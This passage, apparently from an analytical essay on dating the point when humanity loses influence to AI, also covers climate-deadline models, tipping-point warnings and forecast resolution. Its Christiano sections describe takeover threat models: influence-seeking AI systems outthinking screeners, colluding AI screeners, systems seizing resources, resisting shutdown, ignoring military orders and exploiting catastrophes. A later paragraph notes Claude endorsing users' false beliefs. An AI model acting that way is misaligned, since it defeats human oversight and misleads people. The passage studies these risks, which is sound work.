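The scenario also ends before the collapse that her definition requires. In its last lines, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. That is a reasonable place to stop, but the ending is open, so readers shouldn't cite it as an account of how people lost their last chance.

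Sometimes a shock settles what a slow process had left open. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory sped up the spread of the gauge that became the standard. A gradual-failure story could use a war in the same way, with governments handing their ministries to AI in an emergency and then being unable to take them back in peacetime. The loss would then date from the war, and the writer should present the war as a cause.

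### Christiano's cascade

Part II of Christiano's story also ends with a shock, but it gives a better reason why nobody recovers. Developers keep the AI systems that perform well in training, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends will perform well because doing so helps it gain influence. People can try to screen out such systems, but a system that can outthink the screeners will pass. If the screeners are themselves AI systems, they may be seeking influence too.

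At first, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, though now and then one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a police system might seize resources and resist being shut down. People may fix the small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Eventually, people could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour.

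A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then causes a few systems to fail. This disrupts other systems, and frightened people make things worse. Christiano writes that the key difference from an ordinary accident is that people afterwards share the world with sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of. Those systems could stop people from rebuilding, whereas nobody in Kasirzadeh's scenario clearly has both the power and the motive to stop them.

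In Christiano's account, people would probably have survived the same shock ten years earlier, because they depended less on automation and the systems still had reason to behave. He includes some failures from that period, which people get through. The shock can also be local, so it is closer to the modest perturbation in Kasirzadeh's theory.

Christiano also describes a similar ending with no overt catastrophe. Military leaders issue an order, and the machines ignore it. The leaders panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same machines, and by then "the game may be up". The shock doesn't explain the loss of control, since people can lose control without it.

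After people lose the ability to recover from a mass failure, they might still be able to prevent one, so that stage isn't quite a point of no return. Christiano mentions a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. People could still avoid the failure as long as they could finish that effort before the next serious shock. They might not have long, since the systems now stand to gain from a catastrophe.

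Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned that last step in the comments. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they might police one another and guard against catastrophe. He wrote that humanity might be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such an event likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the systems might expect to lose their influence to people eventually, and so prefer to act first. He added that such failures don't need especially strong coordination, giving the example of the many Chinese commanders who became warlords during the same period.

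Ngo returned to the post about a year later and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He complained that Part II doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether the AIs would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. A writer who borrows Christiano's ending should answer these questions, because the date of the loss depends on the answers. If the AIs need armies, people might be safe until they automate their armed forces. If controlling power and water is enough, the loss could come much earlier.

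### What Vox's readers would have learned

Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that the first scenario in Christiano's post ends in "human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created". He also described a breakdown of society, after which highly persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow. He took "influence" to mean influence over other people, such as a founder's influence over investors.

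Readers of that account might reasonably conclude that people could recover by ignoring the advice. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake. He had meant something far worse, with control of the military as a central example of "influence", and he thought he should change the word. He also said that Part II "really is more like Terminator", though he considered Vox's account of Part I more accurate. This is only one journalist's reading, but Matthews misunderstood the end state even though he was explaining the post to the public.

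In the comments under the post in 2019, the researcher Carl Shulman brought up the Vox article. He blamed Christiano's wording, which he thought systematically misled readers into believing that no robot armies seize control. Shulman argued that every effective army would be robotic by the time of the catastrophe, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united.

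Christiano replied that people would probably fail before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He admitted that stressing this might make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only buy time. But he thought stressing robot armies could mislead in a similar way, because people would be in trouble with or without them. Shulman accepted that the AIs could act earlier or use other tools, but said they would end up controlling the means of force either way. He suggested that Christiano's focus on how the world gets onto a bad path had made it less clear where the path leads. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state, but stood by the line about military leaders whose orders go unanswered.

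That line is accurate, but its meaning is easy to miss. A reader who thinks of influence as persuasion may mistake an ignored order for a bureaucratic breakdown. Adding a sentence on who commands the weapons afterwards would have made the meaning much clearer.

### Can control stay half lost?

Christiano conceded more about Part I. He expected any AI catastrophe to come only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosively fast technological change, so people would quickly become less able to steer. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. It covers the last period in which people could have acted to avoid doom, and that period might look very brief to an onlooker. If a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the sun) exists in 2050, he added, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow within about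 a year.

Those two years are the most important part of the story for someone looking for the point of no return, so Christiano had good reason to dwell on them. But his closing sentence about the stars was a mistake, because it makes the two years seem like centuries.

Shulman also doubted that the world could stay in the condition Part I describes, where human values survive as one weak force among many. In Shulman's view, people who have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, but if they have lost the power to undo it, their control will keep shrinking until almost none is left. Shulman allowed one exception, a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control.

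Another commenter pointed out that fairly well-aligned AI might go wrong when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan would work if people could check the AI's solutions, but then supervising the AI would have been fairly easy anyway. Even so, Shulman may be right about the two outcomes and have overestimated the chance of recovery.

An unstable condition can also last for some time. In the earlier toy model of a disempowerment spiral, a society that started 2 points from the threshold reached one extreme or the other within nine years. If it had started only 0.01 points away, it would have taken more than twenty. So a story can end with control half lost if the last scene comes soon enough, or if something keeps the balance stable, such as the armies in Shulman's patchwork. Otherwise, the writer should decide which extreme the world reaches.

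They disagreed partly because they had different views of how likely success was. Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. He therefore expected most failures to be close calls, where people had solved enough of the problem to prevent obvious disasters such as machines killing people, at least for a long while. Someone who expects everything to go badly will find total failures more realistic. Two writers can therefore describe the same decline but choose different endings, so it helps if they state how likely they think success is.

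### Matching the ending to the loss

The trigger must not cause what the writer attributes to the erosion. The writer can check this by changing the trigger in three ways. If it strikes ten years earlier, people should survive it. If it is much smaller but strikes at the same time, they should still fail to survive. If it never comes, something else should destroy them before they can repair the damage. Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves the first two results uncertain, mainly because the attack is so large. Christiano's cascade does better on all three, if his influence-seeking systems exist and would act when he expects them to.

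Even if a story passes these tests, its ending is wrong unless it follows from the loss the story describes. Writers often show people losing their jobs and then end with extinction, but unemployment doesn't kill people who still receive food.

| Loss shown in the story | Ending it supports | What a worse ending would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes most jobs | People depend on payments | A reason the payments stop and nobody can restart them |
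| Public trust collapses | People respond badly to a crisis | A reason trust doesn't return in the next generation |
| Ministries can't work without AI | Recovery is slow and expensive | Someone who can block the retraining |
| Machines ignore military orders | People lose control, probably for good | For extinction, a reason the machines kill people or let them die |

The last scene should also make clear who commands armed force, who controls food and power, and how many years have passed since people could last have changed the outcome. Vox's readers learned none of this. If the erosion in the story justifies only the milder ending, the writer has to add the missing cause or accept that ending, even if that means dropping the claim that the loss was permanent.

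## Estimating a date range when nothing visible happens

A writer who wants to say how many years ago people could last have changed the outcome has to date a moment that nobody in the story noticed. Climate scientists have calculated dates like this, such as the last year when cutting emissions could still keep global warming below 2 °C. Nothing visible happens in that year, but anyone can work out which year it is after deciding how fast the world could act and how much risk it would accept.

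### Deadlines for cutting emissions

*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) defines the point of no return as the first year in which it is too late to start cutting emissions. That year depends on the highest acceptable warming in 2100, how fast the world can replace fossil fuels once it starts, and the required probability of staying below the warming limit. These correspond respectively to the outcome, the actions and the tolerance in the definition for human influence.

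In their model, leaving aside technologies that capture or remove carbon dioxide, emissions in year *t* are

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ exp(0.01*t*) × (1 − *m*(*t*)),

where *E*₀ sets the starting level and *m* is the share of energy from sources that emit no greenhouse gases. Before the starting year, *m* stays at 14%, its level in 2015, and emissions grow by 1% a year. Afterwards *m* rises by a fixed number of percentage points a year until emissions reach zero. At 2 points a year, the moderate pace, this takes 43 years, and at 5 points, the fast pace, a little over 17. In an extreme case, which serves as an upper bound, emissions stop at once.

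Aengenheyster and colleagues run each path many times through a simple climate model with random disturbances, fitted to simulations from more detailed models, and count how often warming in 2100 stays below the limit. If the world starts in 2025, it emits 183 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards at the fast pace and 335 billion at the moderate pace. For a 67% chance of staying below the limit, it can emit at most 198 billion tonnes if the limit is 1.5 °C and 424 billion if it is 2 °C. The fast pace therefore just meets the 1.5 °C limit, while the moderate pace meets only the 2 °C limit.

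| Pace | 1.5 °C, 67% chance | 1.5 °C, 95% chance | 2 °C, 67% chance | 2 °C, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2018 | Already passed | 2035 | 2022 |
| Fast | 2027 | 2016 | 2045 | 2032 |
| Extreme | 2034 | 2022 | 2051 | 2038 |

By late 2026, five of these twelve dates had passed without any event to mark them. Even the moderate pace is ambitious, since the share of clean energy rose by less than half a percentage point in the decade before 2015.

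The dates depend heavily on the chosen target and pace. For a 67% chance of meeting the target, relaxing it from 1.5 to 2 °C delays the date by 17 or 18 years, and moving from the moderate to the fast pace delays it by nine or ten. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century would delay the 2 °C date at the moderate pace from 2035 to 2042. By comparison, changing a physical parameter in the model by 10% usually moves the date by four years or less, although the parameter that accounts for other greenhouse gases can move it by eight.

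Later estimates leave less time. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that the world could emit only 250 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of that year and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. That is about six years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. The 2018 budget for the same chance was 247 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 906 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so nearly 600 billion should have remained after eight years at that rate. The two estimates may define the budget slightly differently, but the gap suggests that a recalculation would make the 1.5 °C dates several years earlier.

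These dates also show how much "point of no return" can vary in strength. At the date for a 67% chance, the world still has a 67% chance of meeting its target. If it waits until 2040 and then acts at the moderate pace, it still has a 47% chance of staying below 2 °C. Someone using the 10% tolerance from the earlier coalition example would say that plenty of hope remained. Missing the target isn't necessarily permanent either, because the calculation only covers the temperature in 2100.

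*On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, deals more explicitly with delay. Because of technological, economic and institutional obstacles, emissions start falling only some years after people decide to act, and carbon dioxide keeps accumulating for a while after emissions begin to fall. The points of no return came around 2050 when van Zalinge and colleagues assumed that people could control the concentration of carbon dioxide directly, and about 30 years earlier when they assumed that people could control only emissions. Governments facing a loss of influence to AI would have similar delays, since they can pass a law long before any ministry has the staff to carry it out.

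### A toy model of lost influence

The same reasoning works for human influence, though nobody has an agreed scale for it, so the numbers in this toy model are invented. Let *x* be human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). It starts at 0.9 and falls by *e* a year as AI replaces people. (Here *e* stands for erosion, not the mathematical constant.) If people resist as hard as they can, they add *a* times *x* a year, so they can do less as their influence shrinks. Under full resistance, the yearly change in influence is

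*ax* − *e*,

which is positive only while *x* is greater than *e*/*a*. Below that limit, people go on losing influence however hard they resist.

With *a* = 0.10 and *e* = 0.05, the limit is 0.5. If nobody resists, influence falls by 0.05 every year and reaches the limit in year 8. On a chart, the decline is a straight line, so nothing distinguishes year 8 from any other year.

Because the decline is a straight line, the date of the point of no return, *T*, has a simple formula:

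*T* = 0.9/*e* − 1/*a*

The first term is the year in which influence would run out if nobody resisted. The second is how many years earlier the point of no return comes. With *a* = 0.10, this gap is ten years, whether the erosion is fast or slow. Doubling *a* to 0.20 shortens the gap to five years, which moves the point of no return from year 8 to year 13.

| Yearly erosion | Weak resistance (*a* = 0.05) | Medium resistance (*a* = 0.10) | Strong resistance (*a* = 0.20) |
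|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.03 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 25 |
| *e* = 0.05 | Already passed | Year 8 | Year 13 |
| *e* = 0.08 | Already passed | Year 1.25 | Year 6.25 |

If resistance takes three years to organise, people have to start three years before these dates. With medium resistance, they have to start by year 17 for the slowest erosion and by year 5 for the middle one. For the fastest erosion, the deadline has already passed when the story begins, even though people still have 90% of full influence.

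As in the earlier model of a disempowerment spiral, people could hardly tell from early results whether they had started in time. In the middle case, influence rises by about 0.005 in the first year if full resistance takes effect in year 7, and falls by about 0.005 if it takes effect in year 9. People need 21 years to get back to 0.9 if they start in year 7, but have no influence left after 23 years if they start in year 9.

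### Turning the model into a range

Watching influence decline helps people estimate *e*. Suppose they know the starting level and measure influence once a year, with an error of up to about 0.1 in most years. If their best estimate of *e* is 0.05, then after four years they can say with 95% confidence that the point of no return falls between year 3 and year 18. After eight years the range narrows to between year 6 and year 11, but by then the point of no return has arrived.

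Both ranges assume that people know *a*, which is harder to learn. While nobody resists, the decline looks the same whether resistance would be weak or strong. People can learn about *a* only from attempts to regain influence, such as a strike or a month in which a city runs its waterworks without AI. A society that has never made such an attempt may be unable to estimate its deadline, even if it has measured its decline accurately.

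One way to produce a range is to give each unknown several values and calculate a date for every combination. If the nine combinations in the table are equally likely and organising takes three years, there is a one in three chance that it is already too late to start. Otherwise the last starting date falls between year 3 and year 22.

The same nine dates also give the chance of success for each starting year. People who start at once succeed in six of the nine worlds, or 67%. The chance falls to 44% if they start in year 6 and 22% if they start in year 12. If the lowest acceptable chance of success is 50%, the last starting date is year 5, and if it is 10%, the last date is year 22. Aengenheyster and colleagues similarly present their climate results as a probability that falls the longer the world waits. A curve like this is more useful than a single date because readers can choose their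 own minimum chance of success.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats influence as one number, so it can't represent people losing control of the economy while keeping control of the army. People's opponents never react to resistance, and no foreign government helps. Resistance starts at full strength after the delay, although real movements grow slowly and often split. Jedlička would also expect people to become more willing to fight as their losses mount, but in the model they don't.

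The most dangerous simplification may be the assumption that erosion happens at a constant rate. Suppose *e* is 0.03 for five years and then jumps to 0.08, perhaps because a new generation of AI can do most managers' work. With medium resistance, the limit jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, but influence has already fallen to 0.75. People would have had to start resisting by about year 4 to keep influence above 0.8 until the jump. Someone who had measured the erosion perfectly for the first four years would have put the point of no return in year 20.

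The toy model also makes recovery look more secure than it is. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mathematics of staying within safe limits with ducklings on a river. In their nest, the ducklings are safe without any effort. In some calm stretches of water, they must swim against the current to stay safe, and once they have gone over a waterfall they can't get back up. A region from which no effort can bring them back to safety is a "trench". If safety in the toy model means keeping influence above *e*/*a*, everything below that limit is a trench, and there is no nest. Even people who push their influence back up to 0.9 have to keep resisting forever, because the erosion never stops. A more hopeful model would need a way to end the erosion, such as a treaty that the parties have reasons to keep.

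### Tipping points and hysteresis

A forecaster might try to avoid inventing numbers by looking in real data for signs of an approaching tipping point. Van Ginkel (2020) defines a tipping point in combined social and ecological systems as a threshold at which small changes set off a much larger process, driven by feedback within the system. The idea came from observations of abrupt change in societies, according to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of the subject, although climate scientists and ecologists have since done much of the work on it.

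*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a system moves from one stable state to another and both states are possible under the same conditions. Such changes are hard to undo because of hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

A tax office could show hysteresis, where reversing a cause doesn't reverse its effect. Suppose that people process each tax return for $100, and the office switches to AI when AI becomes cheaper. The experienced staff then leave, and replacing them would add $60 to the cost of each return, so the office will go back to people only if AI costs more than $160. If the price of AI drops to $90 and then rises to $120, the office stays with AI, though it would never have switched at $120.

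Lohmann describes several ways a system can tip. Conditions can change slowly until the old state is no longer stable, as when the price of AI drifts below $100. A shock can push the system over while the old state is still stable, as when a strike forces the office to use AI at a price of $120. Conditions can also change too quickly for the system to keep up. If the price fell gradually to $105, the staff might become more efficient and keep their jobs, but if it fell that far in one month, they might panic and resign.

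The possibility of tipping tends to make the point of no return come earlier. Van Zalinge and colleagues compared two versions of a simple climate model, and the points of no return came four to seven years earlier in the version that could tip than in the one that couldn't.

But a system can pass a tipping point and still be recoverable. Ecologists have described many ecosystems that change slowly and smoothly after passing a threshold, especially across whole regions. Such changes are easy to miss or deny, but they leave people some borrowed time to restore safer conditions before the new state becomes established. Lohmann describes a similar window of opportunity in parts of the climate system. The point of no return then comes after the tipping point, when people can no longer restore those conditions in time. If organising a response takes longer than the borrowed time lasts, the point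 of no return comes before the tipping point.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems show a warning sign called critical slowing down before they tip. A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance, but it returns more and more slowly as it approaches the kind of tipping point where its present state stops being stable.

Suppose a healthy system corrects half of any disturbance each month. A disturbance of 8 units shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. Near the tipping point, the system might correct only a tenth each month, so the same disturbance shrinks to 7.2, then 6.5, then 5.8. Each month's figure then resembles the previous month's much more closely, and autocorrelation, which measures this resemblance, rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Disturbances also pile up because earlier ones haven't faded when new ones arrive. If the random shocks stay the same size, the variance (a measure of how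 widely the figures swing) becomes about four times as large.

The method has had some success in hindsight. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an analysis of Pacific sediments that record the planet's shift from a hot climate to an icy one roughly 34 million years ago. Critical slowing down predicted this change very well. But the researchers, unlike a forecaster, already knew that the climate had tipped.

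Lohmann says the signals can fail because they depend on the system staying close to a steady state while conditions change slowly. If conditions change quickly, the slowing may become detectable only long after the system has passed its threshold. When Lohmann simulated a simple system under steady pressure, the signals became strong only shortly before the visible collapse, well past the threshold. They were even weaker when measured in single histories, which are all we can observe in the real world, than when measured across thousands of simulations.

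The signals also don't always appear in what seems the obvious measurement. In several models of a collapse of Atlantic currents, the strength of the circulation gives no warning. Fluctuations can grow in a system that isn't about to tip. Even a genuine signal doesn't show whether the coming change is large or small. Finding that out takes a detailed model of the system. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signals' appeal was that they seemed to work without one.

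### Predictions from the 2000s to never

Estimating a date from such signals is harder than detecting them. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested three methods that predict when a system will tip by extrapolating past changes in its stability. They first simulated 10,000 histories of a system that cannot tip, so any predicted date would be wrong. One method gave a date every time, another in about three quarters of cases, and the best of the three in about half.

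In 2023 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen predicted that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, would tip around the middle of this century. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other records of sea surface temperature, the predicted date moved from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they also changed which parts of the ocean they used to estimate the strength of the currents, some dates fell beyond the year 4700. Allowing for errors in the records gave a range from 2050 to infinity.

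Changes in how data are collected can look like signs of an approaching tipping point. Ships and satellites now cover the oceans far better than ships did in 1870, and researchers have to fill the early gaps with estimates, which can make past temperatures seem to fluctuate less than they did. Temperatures then appear to fluctuate more over time, as they would near a tipping point. A record of human influence over several decades would have the same problem if researchers changed its questions or added countries halfway through.

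The three methods also assume that whatever is pushing the system will keep changing at the same rate. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that emissions may not follow their past trend, and the jump in erosion in the toy model shows how badly wrong an estimated date can be when the rate changes.

Despite this, they consider it much safer to detect a loss of stability than to predict when a system will tip. Several records of the Atlantic currents show a loss of stability even after accounting for errors in the data. This finding means only that the currents have become less stable, and it doesn't assume that they will ever collapse.

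### Would societies give a warning?

Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk relies on tipping points. She compares a society that passes a critical threshold to a glass that shatters under growing pressure. If she is right, a society might recover more slowly from scandals, strikes and market crashes before it breaks. She suggests setting thresholds by combining risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring.

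A gradual decline like the one in the toy model would give no such warning. If nobody resists, nothing pulls influence back up after a shock, whether the shock comes in year 1 or year 15, so the speed of recovery doesn't change as year 8 approaches. Critical slowing down happens when a system's current state becomes less stable, but the point of no return depends on what people could achieve by trying something they aren't yet doing.

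Many real declines may be smooth too. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) suggests that living systems may respond to pressure gradually and avoid tipping altogether because they vary and adapt. It cites an extensive analysis of field data that rarely detected abrupt responses to small changes in conditions. People adapt more deliberately than forests do and may also respond to forecasts of decline, so there is even less reason to expect a society to have a sharp threshold.

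Even if a threshold existed, the shortage of data would be a problem. With 20 yearly measurements of human influence, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way, which makes it hard to tell a healthy society from one close to tipping. Ben-Yami and colleagues used 50-year windows for their ocean records, but AI could transform an economy several times over in that time.

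Nobody has seen a society permanently lose its influence to AI, so there are also no past cases to learn from. According to Boettiger (2013), predicting a sudden shift in an ecosystem once required the right model of it, which meant having already seen the shift happen. Machine learning doesn't obviously solve this problem, since *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such methods detect tipping points in artificial data but that researchers have hardly tested them on real data.

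The idea behind critical slowing down may still be useful on a small scale, where people can create the disturbance themselves. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week every year and record how long its staff take to restore normal service. If they take two days in 2030, four in 2032 and nine in 2034, the office is losing its ability to manage without AI, even if its ordinary performance figures improve every year. These measurements wouldn't give a deadline, but they would help people estimate *a*, which they can't do just by watching the decline.

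## Writing forecasts that can be checked

A forecaster's date range for when people will lose their last chance doesn't show whether the forecaster is good at making such estimates. Forecasters usually test this by giving probabilities for many questions, waiting for the answers, and checking whether about 70% of the events they called 70% likely happened. Each question needs a resolution rule, which specifies in advance what counts as a yes or a no, who decides, and by when.

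Nobody can write a good resolution rule for "When will human influence become unrecoverable?" The event leaves no record, and later events can only show that it hadn't happened by a given date. If people regain their influence in 2070, they hadn't passed the point of no return in 2050. But if they haven't regained it by 2070, they might still do so in 2090, so a judge can't yet rule that the point has passed.

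Judges would also disagree about what they were looking for. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions of "loss of control" over AI. It found that control is lost under the International AI Safety Report's definition only if there is no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The paper left human disempowerment out of its own classification because it was too uncertain. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 project with 22 forecasters and experts, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. People whose forecasts differ this much may also disagree about whether the catastrophe has happened.

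The people affected may also be unable to judge whether they are still in charge. If AI systems supply the news, the official statistics and judges' legal advice, a panel in 2060 could sincerely report that people are in charge when they are not. Something similar already happens to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, including some in which users adopted and then acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed. Most of these users continued to hold those beliefs rather than expressing regret.

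### Forecasting the loss directly

Critch's stories about the production web give no dates, but *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) does. Critch put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and dies out as a result, at about 35%. He gave an additional 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI, and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed 80% of this second probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

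The two probabilities add up to 85%, which leaves humanity a 15% chance of surviving. They also imply that if people get through the early danger, their chance of dying out gradually is 50/65, or about 77%.

In Critch's forecast, the decade from 2030 to 2040 seems to be when extinction would become inevitable, since he describes the earlier route in terms of developments that "seal our fate" before everyone is dead. Nobody could check such a forecast of a point of no return at the time. If people are alive and fairly comfortable in 2041, Critch's figures still allow for a large chance that their fate is already sealed, and he names no observation that would settle whether it is.

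The deaths are easier to check, although nobody would be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true. Critch's figures imply at least a 68% chance that everyone is dead by 2050. If people are still alive then, more than twenty years of waiting will have produced only modest evidence, favouring a sceptic who had put the risk at 1% over Critch by about three to one. In a reply to a reader, Critch put the chance of everyone being dead by 2050 at about 85%, which would raise the ratio to almost seven to one.

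Critch describes much the same mechanism as in the production web, and it is more useful than his dates. A statistical office could count how many mines and power stations run without human staff, and check whether industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and education, are languishing as he expects. Critch also thinks that between 1% and 10% of AI developers feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. His estimate is an impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and an anonymous survey could test it.

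Surveys have mostly asked about the outcome without asking when it would happen. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% for a version that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

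These medians are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, so the narrower question should have received the lower median, but its median was twice as high. The groups answering each version weren't identical, but they were large, with 1,321 answers to the general version and 661 to the one about control. Naming a particular cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

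The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who thinks extinction almost impossible and permanent disempowerment fairly likely can give the same answer as one who thinks the reverse. It includes no test for whether disempowerment is permanent. That matters little for a survey of opinion, but it means nobody will ever be able to score the answers.

### What expert panels ask now

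The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth round, held in May and June 2026. Most of the questions have thresholds that can be checked by counting.

| Question | Median expert forecast |
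|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | 62% |
| Will an AI-related catastrophe kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years, by 2100? | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Will the US, the UK or the EU restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% |
| Will at least four of today's ten largest economies be authoritarian by 2040? (Two are now.) | About 25% if AI progress is rapid |

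None of these questions is about a permanent loss of influence. The question about deaths would miss it if people lived on in comfort, as they do in Laine's story of 2040. The question about authoritarian states comes closest, since it concerns who can remove a government. But it uses a published democracy index that describes a single year, and countries can become democratic again.

Some surveys still ask about the loss itself. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. The question has a deadline, but anyone judging the forecasts in 2100 would have to decide what "permanent" means.

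Even a countable threshold can miss the event its author had in mind. On 12 June 2026, just after the ninth round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a government restricting AI. But the question was about restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension didn't count. "No" was the correct answer under the rule, but someone who later sees only that answer might conclude that governments had done nothing.

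Another way to make a vague question answerable is to ask forecasters what a future panel will say about it. The forecast is then about the panel's answers, not the outcome itself. If forecasters expect 30% of a panel in 2050 to say that human influence is beyond recovery, they aren't giving a 30% chance that it is. They might all think recovery is possible and expect 30% of the panel to be wrong. This distinction is easy to miss, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error involving a question framed this way.

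Repeating a question shows how opinion changes. In its eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP repeated a question first asked in 2025 about AI's effect on human society by 2040. If the answers became more pessimistic, readers would need scored forecasts on other questions to judge whether the panel's worries deserved much weight.

### Dating the inevitable

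Historians who ask when an outcome became inevitable face a similar problem, although they know how things turned out. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics make such judgements. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain particular events, such as the rule that nuclear weapons deter great powers from fighting each other. Experts who were strongly committed to such a rule and disliked leaving questions open were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

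In one experiment, specialists looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and judged, for successive dates, how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely a more violent one. These two probabilities should add up to 100%. The total was only slightly higher when the specialists considered all the violent endings together, but it was well over 100% when they judged six narrower sets of violent endings separately and the researchers added up the answers.

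Imagining alternatives in detail made each one seem more likely without making the peaceful ending seem correspondingly less likely. Tetlock and Lebow concluded that experts who work harder at exploring other possible histories are more at risk of assigning too much probability to too many of them, but that those who never explore them may see what happened as too inevitable. In their view, good judgement means estimating the likelihood of both the actual outcome and its alternatives, then adjusting the estimates until they are consistent.

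The same thing could easily move the date of a diffuse point of no return. Suppose that in 2045 one group of experts estimates humanity's chance of recovery at 8%. A second group, with the same information, separately considers six routes to recovery and gives each a 5% chance: new laws, strikes, court rulings, foreign pressure, better AI tools and the bankruptcy of the main AI companies. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. With a tolerance of 10%, the first group would say that humanity had passed the point of no return and the second that it hadn't.

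The recovery test described earlier will tend to produce answers like the second group's, because it asks writers to look for routes one by one. A detailed catastrophe story has the opposite effect, because each plausible step makes the loss easier to believe. A forecaster can reduce both biases by estimating the chance of recovery and the chance of permanent loss separately, and breaking each into the same number of parts. If the two estimates add up to 130%, at least one is too high.

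*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts published on LessWrong in April 2026, would benefit from forecasts that can be checked. It asks whether the AI safety community has passed the point after which doom is both likely and "effectively outside of our control". Like Kokotajlo's definition, this is about a small group. One reader objected that this was a bad definition of losing, because other people might still be able to influence the outcome.

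The series starts with the plan its author thinks the community was following in 2024. Companies would voluntarily commit to pausing at dangerous levels of capability, which would give people more time. Researchers would then use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to help develop technical and political solutions. By 2026, many of the policy plans had failed, AI was advancing quickly, some ambitious research had not succeeded, and much of the community had staked its independence on Anthropic.

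Even so, *Have we already lost?* answers no. Its third part points out that nearly everyone would oppose a misaligned superintelligence, that the American public distrusts AI, and that government safety institutes have survived. Anthropic has become competitive with OpenAI, and improvised safety methods have kept working longer than some people expected. European governments, having fallen out with the United States, might now take drastic action if convinced of the danger.

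This list may well support the conclusion, but the same kind of exercise inflated the totals in Tetlock and Lebow's experiment. The posts about failed plans could just as easily make defeat seem too certain. The author gives no probability for either answer, so readers can't check whether the reasons for hope and despair have pushed the two probabilities above 100% in total, and nobody will be able to score the "no" later.

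Several of the reasons would make good forecasting questions. One reader asked what a European leader could do to slow down an American AI company, and suggested that the Netherlands could refuse to supply equipment for making advanced chips. A forecaster could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, the Dutch government will restrict those exports and cite the danger of AI as its reason. One "no" would mean little, but if the author had written down ten such questions in April 2026, with a probability for each, a long run of "no" answers would show that people had less influence than the series assumed.

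### Replacing the point with things people can count

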